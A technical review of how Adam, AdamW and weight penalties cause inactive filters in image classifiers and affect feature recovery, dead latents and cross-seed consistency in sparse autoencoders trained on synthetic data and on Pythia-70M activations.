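Decoupled decay bypasses Adam's rescaling of the penalty, so that rescaling can't explain why 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 filters still became inactive. Mehta and colleagues propose that Adam also learns more selective filters, which respond to fewer inputs. In the sixth layer of their CIFAR-100 network, with a penalty too weak to eliminate filters, Adam learned positive scales and negative offsets, so each filter fired on at most about half of its inputs. SGD learned some positive offsets, and those filters fired on more than half. When the L2 coefficient was ten times larger, 64 per cent of the filters in this layer became inactive under Adam, while the selectivity of the SGD filters hardly changed.

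On this account, AdamW removes the extra shrinkage caused by rescaling but still learns selective filters. The loss rarely updates these filters, so weight decay eliminates them. This explanation fits the pattern across layers, since later layers tend to learn more selective filters. With an L2 coefficient of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, Adam lost 59 per cent of the filters in the first layer and 98 per cent in the last, while SGD lost 86 per cent in the first and none in the last.

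Mehta and colleagues also predicted that AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, would lose fewer filters. AMSGrad divides by the largest value that the running average of squared gradients has reached, so the penalty's steps don't grow when a filter goes a long time without activating. On CIFAR-100, 13 per cent of filters became inactive under AMSGrad, compared with 47 per cent under Adam, at similar test error. This supports the rescaling part of their explanation. They leave open why Adam learns selective filters. The comparison with SGD doesn't isolate the effect of selectivity, because the two optimisers also differ in how strongly the loss pushes weights back up between decay steps.

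On CIFAR-100, raising the batch size from 20 to 160 while holding the number of training steps constant also reduced the share of inactive filters, from 57 to 29 per cent. Mehta and colleagues explain this by saying that larger batches update selective filters more often. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, also found more dead units with smaller batches, but they attribute this to gradient noise. Noise can make a live unit go dead, but a dead unit has no gradient, so gradient noise cannot revive it. In small networks trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, gradient noise alone produced about as many dead units as ordinary SGD. Gaussian noise, which also moves the weights of dead units, produced far fewer.

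This second mechanism doesn't require a weight penalty. A unit that dies without a penalty keeps its weights, so Yaguchi and colleagues' test would not detect it. Mehta and colleagues may have seen slight evidence of this mechanism. Without any penalty, 3 per cent of their CIFAR-10 filters never fired under Adam, although none had a scale near zero. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also found a large difference between Adam and SGD with momentum, which they attribute mainly to the values of β₁, β₂ and ε.

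A task that needs most of a network's filters should leave fewer selective ones for the penalty to eliminate. Mehta and colleagues found this when they moved from 10 classes to 100, but the number of classes changed along with the difficulty. To keep the number of classes fixed, they rendered the same 30 kinds of object against plain and cluttered backgrounds. With plain backgrounds, 70 per cent of filters were inactive, compared with 57 per cent with cluttered ones. Shrinking the network to about a quarter of its filters had a similar effect, reducing the inactive share from 70 to 23 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 46 per cent to zero on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, almost no filters became inactive, but the learning rate was also ten times lower.

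### Linear or doubly exponential decay

Yaguchi and colleagues' theorem states that a silent weight falls like exp(−2ᵗ) after t steps, but Adam's update rule gives a roughly linear fall at first. Taken literally, their formula would put the weight near 10⁻²⁸ after six steps. That is impossible if Adam moves the weight by about one learning rate per step, a step size that *Spec2Weights* (2026) also derives.

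The proof supports a weaker result, in which the exponent doubles over a fixed number of steps instead of at every step. In the earlier example, with a weight of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.0002, each doubling takes about 55,000 steps. The proof also guarantees that the weight keeps its sign, but only while the weight is larger than about 32 times the learning rate, or 0.006 in the example.

The weight actually falls much faster than this bound. The fall is nearly linear at first, and as older, larger gradients fade from v̂, each step removes a growing fraction of what is left. Continuing the earlier step-by-step calculation gives a weight of roughly 10⁻⁶ after 1,000 steps and 10⁻¹⁰ after 1,400, consistent with the theorem's claim that the decay becomes faster than exponential. For an SAE, the nearly linear phase matters more, because a latent can stop firing long before its weights reach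 zero. The later phase mainly determines whether a weight falls below a threshold as small as 10⁻¹⁵.

### Why the two studies disagree about AdamW

On CIFAR-10, Yaguchi and colleagues found no zero weight vectors under AdamW. Mehta and colleagues found 40 per cent of filters inactive at the weakest decoupled decay they tried, and more at every stronger setting. Differences in decay strength, learning-rate schedule and thresholds can account for the conflicting results.

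In Mehta and colleagues' version of decoupled decay, a coefficient of 0.0001 removes one part in 10,000 of a parameter's current value at each step. A scale that starts at 1 and receives no other updates falls below their threshold of 0.001 after about 69,000 steps, or 17 per cent of the training run.

Yaguchi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 64. The decay coefficient was 0.0005, and the learning rate started at 0.0005 and halved every 25 epochs. If their AdamW multiplied the two, as PyTorch does, a weight that was silent throughout would have kept 99 per cent of its starting size. If the decay followed only the schedule, as in Loshchilov and Hutter's formula, the weight would have shrunk to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of its starting size. Either way, it would have stayed far above the threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, so AdamW would have scored zero even if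 many filters had died. Mehta and colleagues' AdamW run would probably have scored zero too, since a weight that was silent from the first step would have kept about 10⁻¹⁴ of its starting size.

The results for AMSGrad support this explanation. Yaguchi and colleagues found no reduction on CIFAR-10 with an L2 coefficient of 0.0005, but Mehta and colleagues found 47 per cent of filters inactive with a coefficient of only 0.0001. Decoupling can't explain the difference, because both groups used AMSGrad with an ordinary L2 penalty.

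Yaguchi and colleagues measured the weight vector that feeds a unit, whereas Mehta and colleagues measured the scale that batch normalisation applies afterwards. Batch normalisation largely cancels changes in the vector's length, so a unit with a short vector can still work normally, but a small scale directly weakens the unit's output. Units can also disappear without batch normalisation. When Yaguchi and colleagues removed it from their MNIST network, the share of zero vectors under Adam with L2 rose from 70 to 82 per cent.

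### Later evidence

Later studies support parts of this picture, but none of those below repeats the full 2018 comparison. *Neural network relief* (2021) pruned a CIFAR-10 classifier in five rounds. With a weight decay of 0.0005, the network trained with Adam shrank by a factor of about 14.5 without losing accuracy, while the one trained with SGD shrank by a factor of about 4.5 and lost half a percentage point.

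*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition and generally reproduced its Adam results under AdamW by using about 1,000 times the weight decay. Under the update rules, this factor would match a typical gradient of about 0.001. Rare units usually have smaller gradients and would need a larger factor. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) used the same ratio in one comparison, with an L2 penalty of 0.0001 in Adam and a decay of 0.1 in AdamW. It also reports that accuracy under Adam dropped sharply as the L2 penalty increased, and takes this as a sign of extreme sparsity. The ratio in Mehta and colleagues' main comparison was also 1,000 in PyTorch's terms, yet Adam with L2 lost far more filters than AdamW.

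AdamW can avoid a solution that the L2-penalised objective favours. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ₂-regularization on the loss landscape*, derive conditions under which setting every weight to zero is optimal for a two-layer ReLU network with an L2 penalty. In their experiments, the weights collapsed under SGD but not under AdamW, which is consistent with AdamW not minimising the L2 objective. Decoupled weight decay can also leave few units dead. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) counted dead units in networks trained on synthetic arithmetic with AdamW and another optimiser, Muon, with and without weight decay. Between 0.1 and 4.4 per cent of 16,384 units were dead, and within a run the count followed the weight-decay schedule.

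Weight decay may also merge units. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) fitted a small ReLU network to four data points and found that decay made the surviving neurons line up in a few shared directions, while the dead neurons kept their scattered directions and shrank towards zero. Without decay, the same network fitted the data quickly but its neurons did not line up.

Some differences between Adam and SGD have causes other than weight decay. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks on a series of changing tasks. With Adam, 68 and 51 per cent of the units in two layers became inactive, compared with 32 and 23 per cent with SGD. The output weights of the Adam networks grew tenfold, so excessive weight shrinkage is unlikely to be the whole cause.

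### From classifiers to sparse autoencoders

SAEs share several of the conditions that put classifier units at risk. They usually have ReLU or TopK activations, researchers commonly train them with Adam, and many of their latents fire rarely. The gaps between activations are probably much longer in an SAE. A filter can fire at up to about 1,000 positions in each CIFAR image, or 40,000 in a batch of 40 images, whereas an SAE latent can fire only once per activation vector, or 4,096 times in the earlier example. An equally strong L2 penalty could therefore do more damage in an SAE.

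Standard SAE recipes have no weight decay, and in the 2018 experiments almost no filters became inactive without a penalty. The figures of 70 and 40 per cent therefore don't predict how many latents die in an ordinary SAE. Sparsity penalties, unit-norm decoders and auxiliary losses, which these classifiers lacked, can also kill or protect latents in an SAE.

Classifiers and SAEs also have different training objectives. Mehta and colleagues trained on the same images for 325 epochs, and the average training loss on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.06 with Adam and L2. As a classifier fits its training data, the loss gradients that oppose the L2 penalty become small. An SAE never reconstructs its inputs perfectly, so a latent that fires usually still receives a useful gradient.

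Redundancy may also be less common in SAEs. A digit classifier can work without 1,700 of its 2,000 units, but each feature an SAE misses adds to its reconstruction error unless another latent represents it. The effect of weight decay also depends on the SAE's design. In *SplInterp* (2025), a little weight decay improved ReLU SAEs trained with SGD, while any amount made TopK SAEs worse.

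## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

In the image-classifier studies, researchers could count lost units but not lost features, because they had no list of the features. With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the features in advance by drawing a set of directions. For each input, the experimenter randomly decides which features are present and how strongly, then adds up the corresponding vectors. The experimenter then trains an SAE on these sums and compares its decoder vectors, together known as its dictionary, with the directions that generated the data.

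### Telling the objective from the optimiser

When an SAE learns the wrong features from synthetic data, comparing its training loss with the loss of an SAE built by hand from the true features, on the same data, helps to explain why. If the learned SAE has the lower loss, the wrong features score better on the objective, and minimising it more effectively would not help. If the learned SAE has the higher loss, training missed a better solution, and the cause lies in the optimisation, which includes the learning rate, starting weights and number of steps as well as the choice of optimiser. If the losses are equal, the objective does not distinguish between the two solutions, and the starting weights or a small influence such as weight decay could determine which one training reaches.

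The comparison is fair only if both losses include the sparsity penalty and the hand-built SAE has a good encoder. With AdamW, weight decay alone can make a run settle at a higher loss than the true dictionary, because decoupled decay is not part of the loss and keeps pulling the weights away from the minimum.

A related test starts training at the true dictionary. If the weights move away while the loss falls, the true dictionary does not minimise the objective. If they stay there, but runs from random starting weights end elsewhere at a higher loss, the optimiser is failing to reach the true dictionary.

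### Composed features in two dimensions

An SAE could represent a green circle with one latent for "green" and another for "circle", or with a single latent for "green circle". In 2024, researchers posted a small experiment on this question to an online forum. Their data had two pairs of features, x₁ and x₂, and y₁ and y₂. Every input contained one feature from each pair, and all four combinations were equally common.

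The researchers trained the subject model to compress these inputs into two dimensions and reconstruct them, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. The model stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. The researchers then trained SAEs on its two-dimensional activations, using Adam with β₁ = 0. The SAEs had a unit-norm decoder and an L1 penalty. The researchers tested a grid of five learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003 and five penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 1, with 125,000 batches of 1,024 inputs per run.

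Most SAEs learned pairs of features instead of individual ones. In the first dataset, the two features in an input always had equal strength. Of five runs with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a penalty coefficient of 0.3, only one found any true features. In the second dataset, the two strengths were independent, and the SAEs still learned pairs at almost every setting in the grid. A few runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found the individual features, but other runs that learned pairs reached a lower loss. This suggests that the objective causes the pairing, although the comparison is only between trained SAEs and doesn't include a hand-built one.

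One commenter on the post explained the preference for pairs geometrically. In his account, weight decay keeps the encoder and decoder weights at the same size s. An input with both features at strength A then needs a total activation of 2A/s² from two single-feature latents, but only √2A/s² from one latent that points diagonally between them. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the diagonal latent.

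The SAEs in the post, as described, had no weight decay, but the argument still holds. Weight decay is needed here only to penalise an SAE for reducing its activations by lengthening its decoder vectors, and a unit-norm decoder already prevents that lengthening. With decoder vectors of length one, the totals are 2A and 1.41A, the same ratio as in the earlier example of two merged features.

The full loss gives the same answer. The researchers divided each input's squared error by its squared length and added the L1 penalty. Suppose the features lie on the axes at unit length, the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, and all offsets are zero. With a penalty coefficient α, the best achievable losses on the first dataset are then

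single features: α − α²/4

pairs: 0.71α − α²/8

At α = 0.3 these are about 0.28 and 0.20. The loss is lower for pairs at every coefficient in the grid, though at α = 0.01 the difference is only 0.003.

On the second dataset, the gap is narrower. If both kinds of SAE reconstruct perfectly, total activation averages 1 for single-feature latents and 0.94 for diagonal latents, whose total is √2 times the larger of the two strengths. This lower total activation is a better explanation for this case than the commenter's, which was that the data's principal components, the directions in which it varies most, lie on the diagonals. Points spread uniformly over a square vary equally in all directions, so their variance doesn't favour the diagonals.

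The researchers also tried inputs that contained only one feature. When these make up 75 per cent of inputs, the average total activation is 0.63 for single-feature latents and 0.77 for diagonal ones, so the true features now have the lower loss. This assumes four latents and features stored along perpendicular axes, as before. On the same assumptions, the true features have the lower loss once about 22 per cent of inputs contain a single feature. More of the lowest-loss SAEs found the true features in the 75 per cent experiment, but not reliably, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty showed a clear trend. By the loss test, the runs that still settled on pairs had an optimisation problem.

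Another commenter noticed that, even on the first dataset, few runs came close to the best solution, which has decoder vectors exactly on the diagonals. He suggested that SAEs with so few parameters easily get stuck in local minima, solutions that no small change improves. The researchers replied that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less, though their results were preliminary. The experiment's results therefore reflect both the objective, which favoured pairs, and the optimiser, Adam, which often failed to find even the best pairs.

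### Whether the true features were in the data

A third commenter questioned whether the SAEs had failed. Many sets of perpendicular directions can describe a two-dimensional space, and the SAE is not given the set the researchers had in mind. On this view, an SAE that represents every input by four diagonal directions has succeeded.

This objection is convincing for the first dataset, as the researchers accepted, because every input lies on a diagonal and no feature ever varies without its partner. It is less convincing for the second, where the strengths along the two axes are independent but those along the diagonals are not, because an input near a corner of the square has a large value on one diagonal and a small one on the other. A method that searched for independent directions could therefore find the original axes from the data, whereas an L1 penalty favours low total activation.

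Weight decay in the subject model is unlikely to have caused the pairs. With PyTorch's version of weight decay, these settings would remove at most about 10 per cent of a weight over the 10,000 training steps, and the trained subject model kept the four features on separate axes. The SAEs always used Adam with the same β₁ and no reported decay, so we can't tell from this experiment how other optimisers would have behaved. The experiment's relevance to language models is also doubtful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained SAEs on the same kind of subject model and found it too simple to be an interesting stand-in for a language model.

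### Recovery with hundreds of features

An L1 penalty can recover the true features when there are more features and more dimensions. In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, generated data from random directions, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features occurred much more often than others, and their occurrences were correlated. They trained SAEs using Adam, a unit-norm decoder and an L1 penalty. For each true feature, they took the highest cosine similarity with any decoder vector, then averaged these values over all features.

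The SAEs recovered nearly all the features across an almost tenfold range of penalty coefficients. Dictionaries between one and eight times the true number of features worked well, although larger ones needed stronger penalties. When the penalty was too weak, the SAEs reconstructed the data well but learned the wrong features. Some latents died when the penalty was too strong or the dictionary was too large. However, an average over all features can hide the loss of a few. One of the researchers behind the 2024 post made a similar point in the comments, noting that such averages do not separate strongly correlated features from the rest.

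*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) found almost no feature recovery in a harder setting. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each feature was present on one input in 32, except that in some pairs the second feature could occur only alongside the first, so it was present on one input in 1,024. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs across ten combinations of nesting, penalty strength and dictionary size, using Adam for 200,000 steps and computing each gradient from all 262,144 training inputs. The decoder had unit norm and a tied initialisation.

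None of the 200 SAEs recovered all 256 features at a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and none contained a latent that met the strict definition of a merged pair. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but the median similarity between a true feature and its closest decoder vector was only 0.47 to 0.73 across settings. The share of latents active per input was also 10 to 28 times the share of true features active.

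Doubling the number of training steps in the setting with the best similarity raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Ordinary Adam with batches of 4,096 inputs reached 0.739 within about 60,000 steps and then stopped improving. A further 3,300 runs with batches of that size produced no full recoveries or merges either. Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents, with the penalty and nesting unchanged, had a larger effect, raising the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

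Plascencia concludes that trained SAEs need not reach the minimum of the sparse-coding objective. This may be due to the limits of the SAE's encoder rather than a failure of Adam. The theory behind the objective allows the best activations to be chosen separately for each input, but an SAE has to compute them with one linear layer and a ReLU, which is much harder when many features overlap.

The data recipe allows a rough version of the loss test. When half of the pairs are nested, about six features are active on an average input. If each encoder vector points along its feature, overlaps between features add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.47 to each response, while the features have strengths between 1 and 2. This noise alone gives a reconstruction loss of about 0.66. The highest average loss among the 200 trained SAEs was 0.0056.

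The sparsity penalty is too weak to make up the difference. At a coefficient of 0.003, where the decoder vectors were closest to the true features, the learned activations would have to sum to more than 200 per input to close the gap. They sum to only about 50 at the random starting weights, and the penalty pushes them down. The learned SAEs therefore almost certainly had a lower loss than the true dictionary with this simple encoder. A better encoder might narrow the gap, but on this estimate the objective and the encoder are more likely causes than the optimiser. Plascencia also attributes the result to the objective, the data and the encoder, after finding the same plateau with both ways of running Adam.

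The weak penalty might partly explain the contrast with Conjecture's results. Conjecture's best coefficients were between 0.03 and 0.3, whereas Plascencia's highest was 0.01, although the two may have scaled reconstruction error differently. At 0.01, leaving out a feature of strength 1.5 adds about 1.1 to the reconstruction loss, while representing it adds 0.015 to the penalty. But similarity to the true features was already falling at 0.01, so a stronger penalty might not have helped. The number of overlapping features may also contribute. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from theory and experiments on synthetic data that SAEs generally fail to recover all features unless the features are extremely sparse.

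### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes the clearest use of the loss test. It studies what happens when L0, the average number of latents active on an input, differs from the average number of features present. Most of its SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch instead of a fixed number per input. The number of active latents can therefore vary between inputs, and the average need not be a whole number.

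In one experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 50 perpendicular features occurred with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.345, so an average input contained about 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several of them. The researchers then built an SAE from the true features, also with an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 inputs was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0. Because the mixed features had a lower loss, better optimisation would not have recovered the true ones.

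A smaller experiment had five features, each present on 40 per cent of inputs. Feature f₀ was correlated with the other four, which were otherwise independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso initialised an SAE with the true features but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. During training, the latents for the other four features each gained a component of f₀, which was positive when the correlations were positive and negative when they were negative.

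A simplified case shows why even a slight mixture pays. Suppose only one latent can be active and the latent for f₁ fires on inputs where f₁ has strength 1. On a fraction q of these, f₀ is also present with strength 1. If the latent's encoder and decoder vectors both tilt from f₁ towards f₀ by an angle θ, the average squared error is

q(1 − sin 2θ) + (1 − q) sin² θ

For small angles, the first term falls in proportion to θ while the second rises only in proportion to θ², so a small enough tilt always reduces the error, no matter how rarely f₀ accompanies f₁. At q = 0.1, the best tilt is about 6 degrees and reduces the error by 11 per cent. In an SAE whose shared offset b already supplies the average amount of f₀, only the departure from that average would matter, which explains why negative correlations produce a tilt in the opposite direction.

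Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result. When L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient-based training moves away from it. Switching from Adam to AdamW would not change this and could only affect how far and how fast the weights move away.

Training on the same data also showed an apparent optimisation failure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 2, raised it steadily to 11 over 25,000 steps and kept it there for another 5,000. The true dictionary is the better solution at an L0 of 11, but many latents were still wrong at the end. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 worked. They conclude that a low L0 leads the SAE into a local minimum that is hard to leave. However, the SAE spent only 5,000 steps at the correct L0, so it may have been recovering slowly.

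When L0 is too high, the hand-built SAE can reconstruct every input without using all its allowed latents, so another dictionary can match its loss but not beat it. At an L0 of 18, the learned SAE had many correct latents and some mixed ones. If weight decay can affect which features an SAE learns in this setting, it would most plausibly do so when L0 is too high, because different dictionaries can then have the same reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test this.

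These results also mean that reconstruction error is a poor guide for choosing an optimiser. At a low L0, an optimiser that reduces the error further may produce an SAE with worse features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors, which become more alike when the same feature is mixed into many latents. On the 50-feature data, this measure was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, two small language models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Single latents and small groups of latents also best predicted labelled properties of text at roughly that L0. Many publicly available SAEs for language models have an L0 below 100.

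Google DeepMind's team found related evidence in language models. They kept the decoders of trained SAEs, discarded the encoders and searched for the best activations on each input. Decoders trained with a high L0 were better than those trained with a low L0, even when the new activations were equally sparse. This suggests that a low L0 during training damages the decoder as well as the encoder.

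### Latents that almost never fire

*SynthSAEBench* uses a much larger synthetic dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each input contains 34 features on average. The features form hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "dog", can occur only with a more general one, such as "animal". The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to represent every feature.

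The benchmark includes several SAE designs, each trained with five seeds and an L0 between 15 and 45. Its main score, F1, measures how accurately each latent detects the feature it matches best, with 1 being perfect. The best design reached about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers given the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the data. However, with fewer latents than features, mixing features can reduce the reconstruction error, so the shortfall does not measure how badly Adam performed.

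Another design in the benchmark, the matching pursuit SAE, is further evidence that the objective can be responsible for poor features. It chooses latents one at a time, always the one that best fits the remaining error. It had the best reconstruction of any design but poor F1 scores. When the experimenters squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its features got worse. They interpret this as the SAE fitting accidental overlaps between features.

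Optimisation may matter more for latents that rarely fire. At an L0 of 15, many latents in the BatchTopK SAEs did not fire for a million inputs, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. Most still fired occasionally over longer periods. *SynthSAEBench* takes this as a sign that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima.

Feature rarity cannot explain these latents. Even the rarest feature occurs on about one input in 2,000, so a latent that detected it would fire around 500 times in a million inputs. These latents fire less than once in a million inputs, so they are not tracking any feature properly. A local minimum is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The benchmark reports no loss comparison for these SAEs, and their L0 of 15 is less than half the average number of features present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that the objective itself favours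 wrong features when L0 is that low.

Some evidence does suggest that silent latents result from a training problem. In SAEs with nested dictionaries, where smaller groups of latents must also reconstruct the input on their own, a better-targeted auxiliary loss reduced the number of silent latents and improved the features, especially at low L0. The main objective stayed the same, so at least some of the silent latents could have learned useful features under it. None of these runs varied the optimiser.

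### Adam against AdamW

No published experiment appears to compare Adam with AdamW for SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features. *SplInterp* varied weight decay in SAEs, but it compared SGD with PAM-SGD, which updates the encoder and decoder in turn, and evaluated the results by test loss.

Test loss can differ greatly between optimisers without any visible difference in the features. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) trained SAEs without a decoder, using Adam and SGD at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, with three seeds per setting. At the highest learning rate, Adam's loss was almost 50 per cent lower than SGD's, but simple classifiers trained on the two sets of latents had nearly the same accuracy, 93.1 and 93.5 per cent. Individual features could still have differed, because classification accuracy is a coarse measure.

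The closest direct comparison of Adam and AdamW on synthetic data is in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025), which trained a classifier, not an SAE. Each of its 200 training examples combined a known feature with noise in 1,000 dimensions. With a weight decay of 0.05 and batches of two examples, the classifier failed to train with Adam. With AdamW, it still trained at a coefficient of 0.5, with results similar to those at 0.01. This difference is consistent with the optimisers' update rules. Since equal coefficients do not mean equally strong decay, an experiment with SAEs would need to try a range of values for each optimiser.

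Existing synthetic datasets would be a poor test of the damage to rare latents expected from the update rules. In *SynthSAEBench*, with 1,024 inputs per batch, even the rarest feature occurs about once every two steps, so a latent that detects it has almost no time to shrink between activations. A feature that occurs once in a million inputs would leave its latent inactive for long enough to shrink, but it would occur only about 200 times in the benchmark's 200 million training inputs, which might be too few for any optimiser to learn it.

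## Weight penalties in sparse autoencoders trained on real data

The true features in real data are unknown, so researchers who add a weight penalty to an SAE have to judge its effect indirectly, for example by checking whether the same latents reappear under another random seed or whether the latents can steer the subject model. Jedryszek and Crook added either an L2 or an L1 penalty on the encoder and decoder weights to the SAE's loss and ran both checks. This L1 penalty is different from the L1 sparsity penalty, which applies to latent activations.

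They use a strict test for whether two SAEs share a latent. They pair the SAEs' latents one to one to maximise the total cosine similarity between decoder vectors, then do the same with the encoder vectors. A latent counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities exceed 0.7.

### Shared latents on MNIST

In the first experiments, Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs directly on the 784 pixels of each MNIST handwritten digit, rather than on a model's activations. They used 1,568 latents, an L1 sparsity penalty and three seeds per setting. The last column of the table converts their percentages into numbers of latents.

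| Weight penalty | Initialisation and decoder | Shared, of all latents | Shared, of live latents | Number shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untied | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| None | Tied, unit-norm decoder | 1.74% | 1.74% | 27 |
| L1, 0.001 | Untied | 3.21% | 0.60% | 50 |
| L1, 0.001 | Tied, unit-norm decoder | 14.07% | 14.10% | 221 |
| L2, 0.00001 | Untied | 4.91% | 2.90% | 77 |
| L2, 0.00001 | Tied, unit-norm decoder | 12.54% | 22.50% | 197 |

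Jedryszek and Crook emphasise the 22.5 per cent in the last row and compare it with 1.9 per cent for the same SAE without a weight penalty. Their table gives 1.74 per cent for that SAE, a difference of two or three latents. The denominator matters more, because at most about 870 of the 1,568 latents can have been live under L2, so part of the rise comes from dividing by a smaller number. The number of shared latents rose about sevenfold under L2 and was higher still under L1.

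The L1 result is the study's best evidence that a weight penalty can do more than reduce the number of live latents. The number of shared latents rose from 27 to 221, while nearly every latent seems to have stayed live, since the shared percentage in that row is almost the same for all latents as for live ones. This doesn't show that L1 is the better penalty, because the two penalties' coefficients differ by a factor of 100 and multiply different quantities.

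The table doesn't isolate the effect of the unit-norm decoder. According to the text, the untied runs lacked this constraint, so both the initialisation and the constraint changed. The table's caption implies that all six settings had the constraint, in which case only the initialisation changed.

Some of the latents shared across seeds in the untied runs were not classed as live. Under L1, 50 latents were shared, but only 0.60 per cent of the live latents were shared, which is at most nine. At least 41 of the 50 therefore failed the test for being alive, as did at least 31 of the 77 shared under L2. Either dead latents can match across seeds, or the test rejects some latents that work.

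Higher consistency may also come from cleaner encoder vectors rather than different features. In the tied SAE without a penalty, 48 per cent of latents had a decoder vector with a similarity above 0.7 to one in another run, but fewer than 2 per cent passed the strict test, which also involves the encoder. One possible reason is that some encoder weights keep their random starting values, because the loss never changes a weight attached to a pixel that is zero in every image. A weight penalty removes this leftover randomness.

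The effect on the measured similarity can be large. Suppose two runs learn the same encoder vector of length 1, and each also keeps an unrelated random part of length n. The cosine similarity between them is then

1 / (1 + n²)

This is 0.5 when n = 1, which is below the cut-off, and 0.8 when n = 0.5, which is above it. The two latents would then have detected the same strokes all along, and the penalty would only have made them count as shared. The decoder results fit this account, since the share of latents with a similar decoder vector in another run hardly changed, from 48 per cent to 52 per cent under L1 and 43 per cent under L2. Cleaner encoder vectors are still useful, but that is a different benefit from finding features that the SAE would otherwise have missed.

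In a separate MNIST run, with untied initialisation, no decoder constraint and a stronger L2 penalty of 0.001, the latents split into two groups. A small group had closely aligned encoder and decoder vectors that looked like clean strokes and curves. Jedryszek and Crook reconstructed 250 images using only the 250 best-aligned latents, then 250 random latents, and then all latents except the best-aligned ones. The aligned group accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct the images.

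### Pythia-70M and the loss of most latents

Jedryszek and Crook ran their language-model experiments on Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the layer 3 residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They used the default training settings from SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, including tied initialisation and a unit-norm decoder. They tested three SAE designs with penalty coefficients of 0, 10⁻¹², 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and values of k from 40 to 320. They compared results across seeds only for TopK SAEs, with coefficients of 0 and 10⁻⁴.

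An L2 penalty of 10⁻⁴ eliminated about 90 per cent of the latents and left roughly 1,000 to 1,700 alive. Among live latents, the shared fraction rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, and the fraction with a similar decoder vector in another run rose from under 10 per cent to about 50 per cent.

The gain is much smaller in numbers of latents than in percentages. Fewer than 328 latents (2 per cent of 16,384) were shared without the penalty, and between 350 and 600 (35 per cent of 1,000 to 1,700) were shared with it. The penalty may have increased the number of reproducible latents by a few tens of per cent or a few times over, depending on how far below 2 per cent the starting figure was. By the looser decoder measure, the number probably fell, from about 1,600 (nearly 10 per cent of 16,384) to between 500 and 850. This measure favours large dictionaries, since each latent has more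 candidates to match and several can match the same one, but it provides no evidence that the penalised SAEs found more features overall.

The penalised SAEs also often appear among the best trade-offs on SAEBench's scores, which include loss recovered and how well latents predict labelled properties of text. This is weak evidence for the penalty, because five of the six coefficients in the sweep are above zero, so penalised runs would fill most of the top places even if the penalty had no effect. At 10⁻¹², it probably had almost none.

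### The test for a live latent

Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as dead if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder vectors is below 0.1. This test uses only the SAE's weights, whereas the usual one runs the SAE on data to see whether the latent activates.

With tied initialisation, the similarity starts at exactly 1. Without a weight penalty or an auxiliary loss, nothing changes the weights of a latent that never fires, so its similarity stays at 1 and the test counts it as live. If an L2 penalty is strong enough to shrink the latent's encoder vector to zero, the test counts it as dead. The test can therefore classify the same silent latent differently in the two conditions it is meant to compare. Silent latents in the unpenalised SAEs would also keep their random starting directions, which almost never match across seeds, so they would lower the shared fraction only for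 those SAEs.

This bias can't easily explain the whole result. If half of the unpenalised latents never fired, at most 4 per cent of the rest would be shared. That figure would reach 35 per cent only if about 94 per cent of the unpenalised latents never fired.

Many unpenalised latents may not have moved far during training. Jedryszek and Crook measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had proposed. At k = 320 it was 0.035 for the unpenalised SAE. Random directions in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M's residual stream have the same expected value, √(2/(512π)) ≈ 0.035. Well-spread learned directions could also give this figure, so it isn't proof. Counting activations in the trained SAEs, which Jedryszek and Crook have released, would settle the question.

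### Steering

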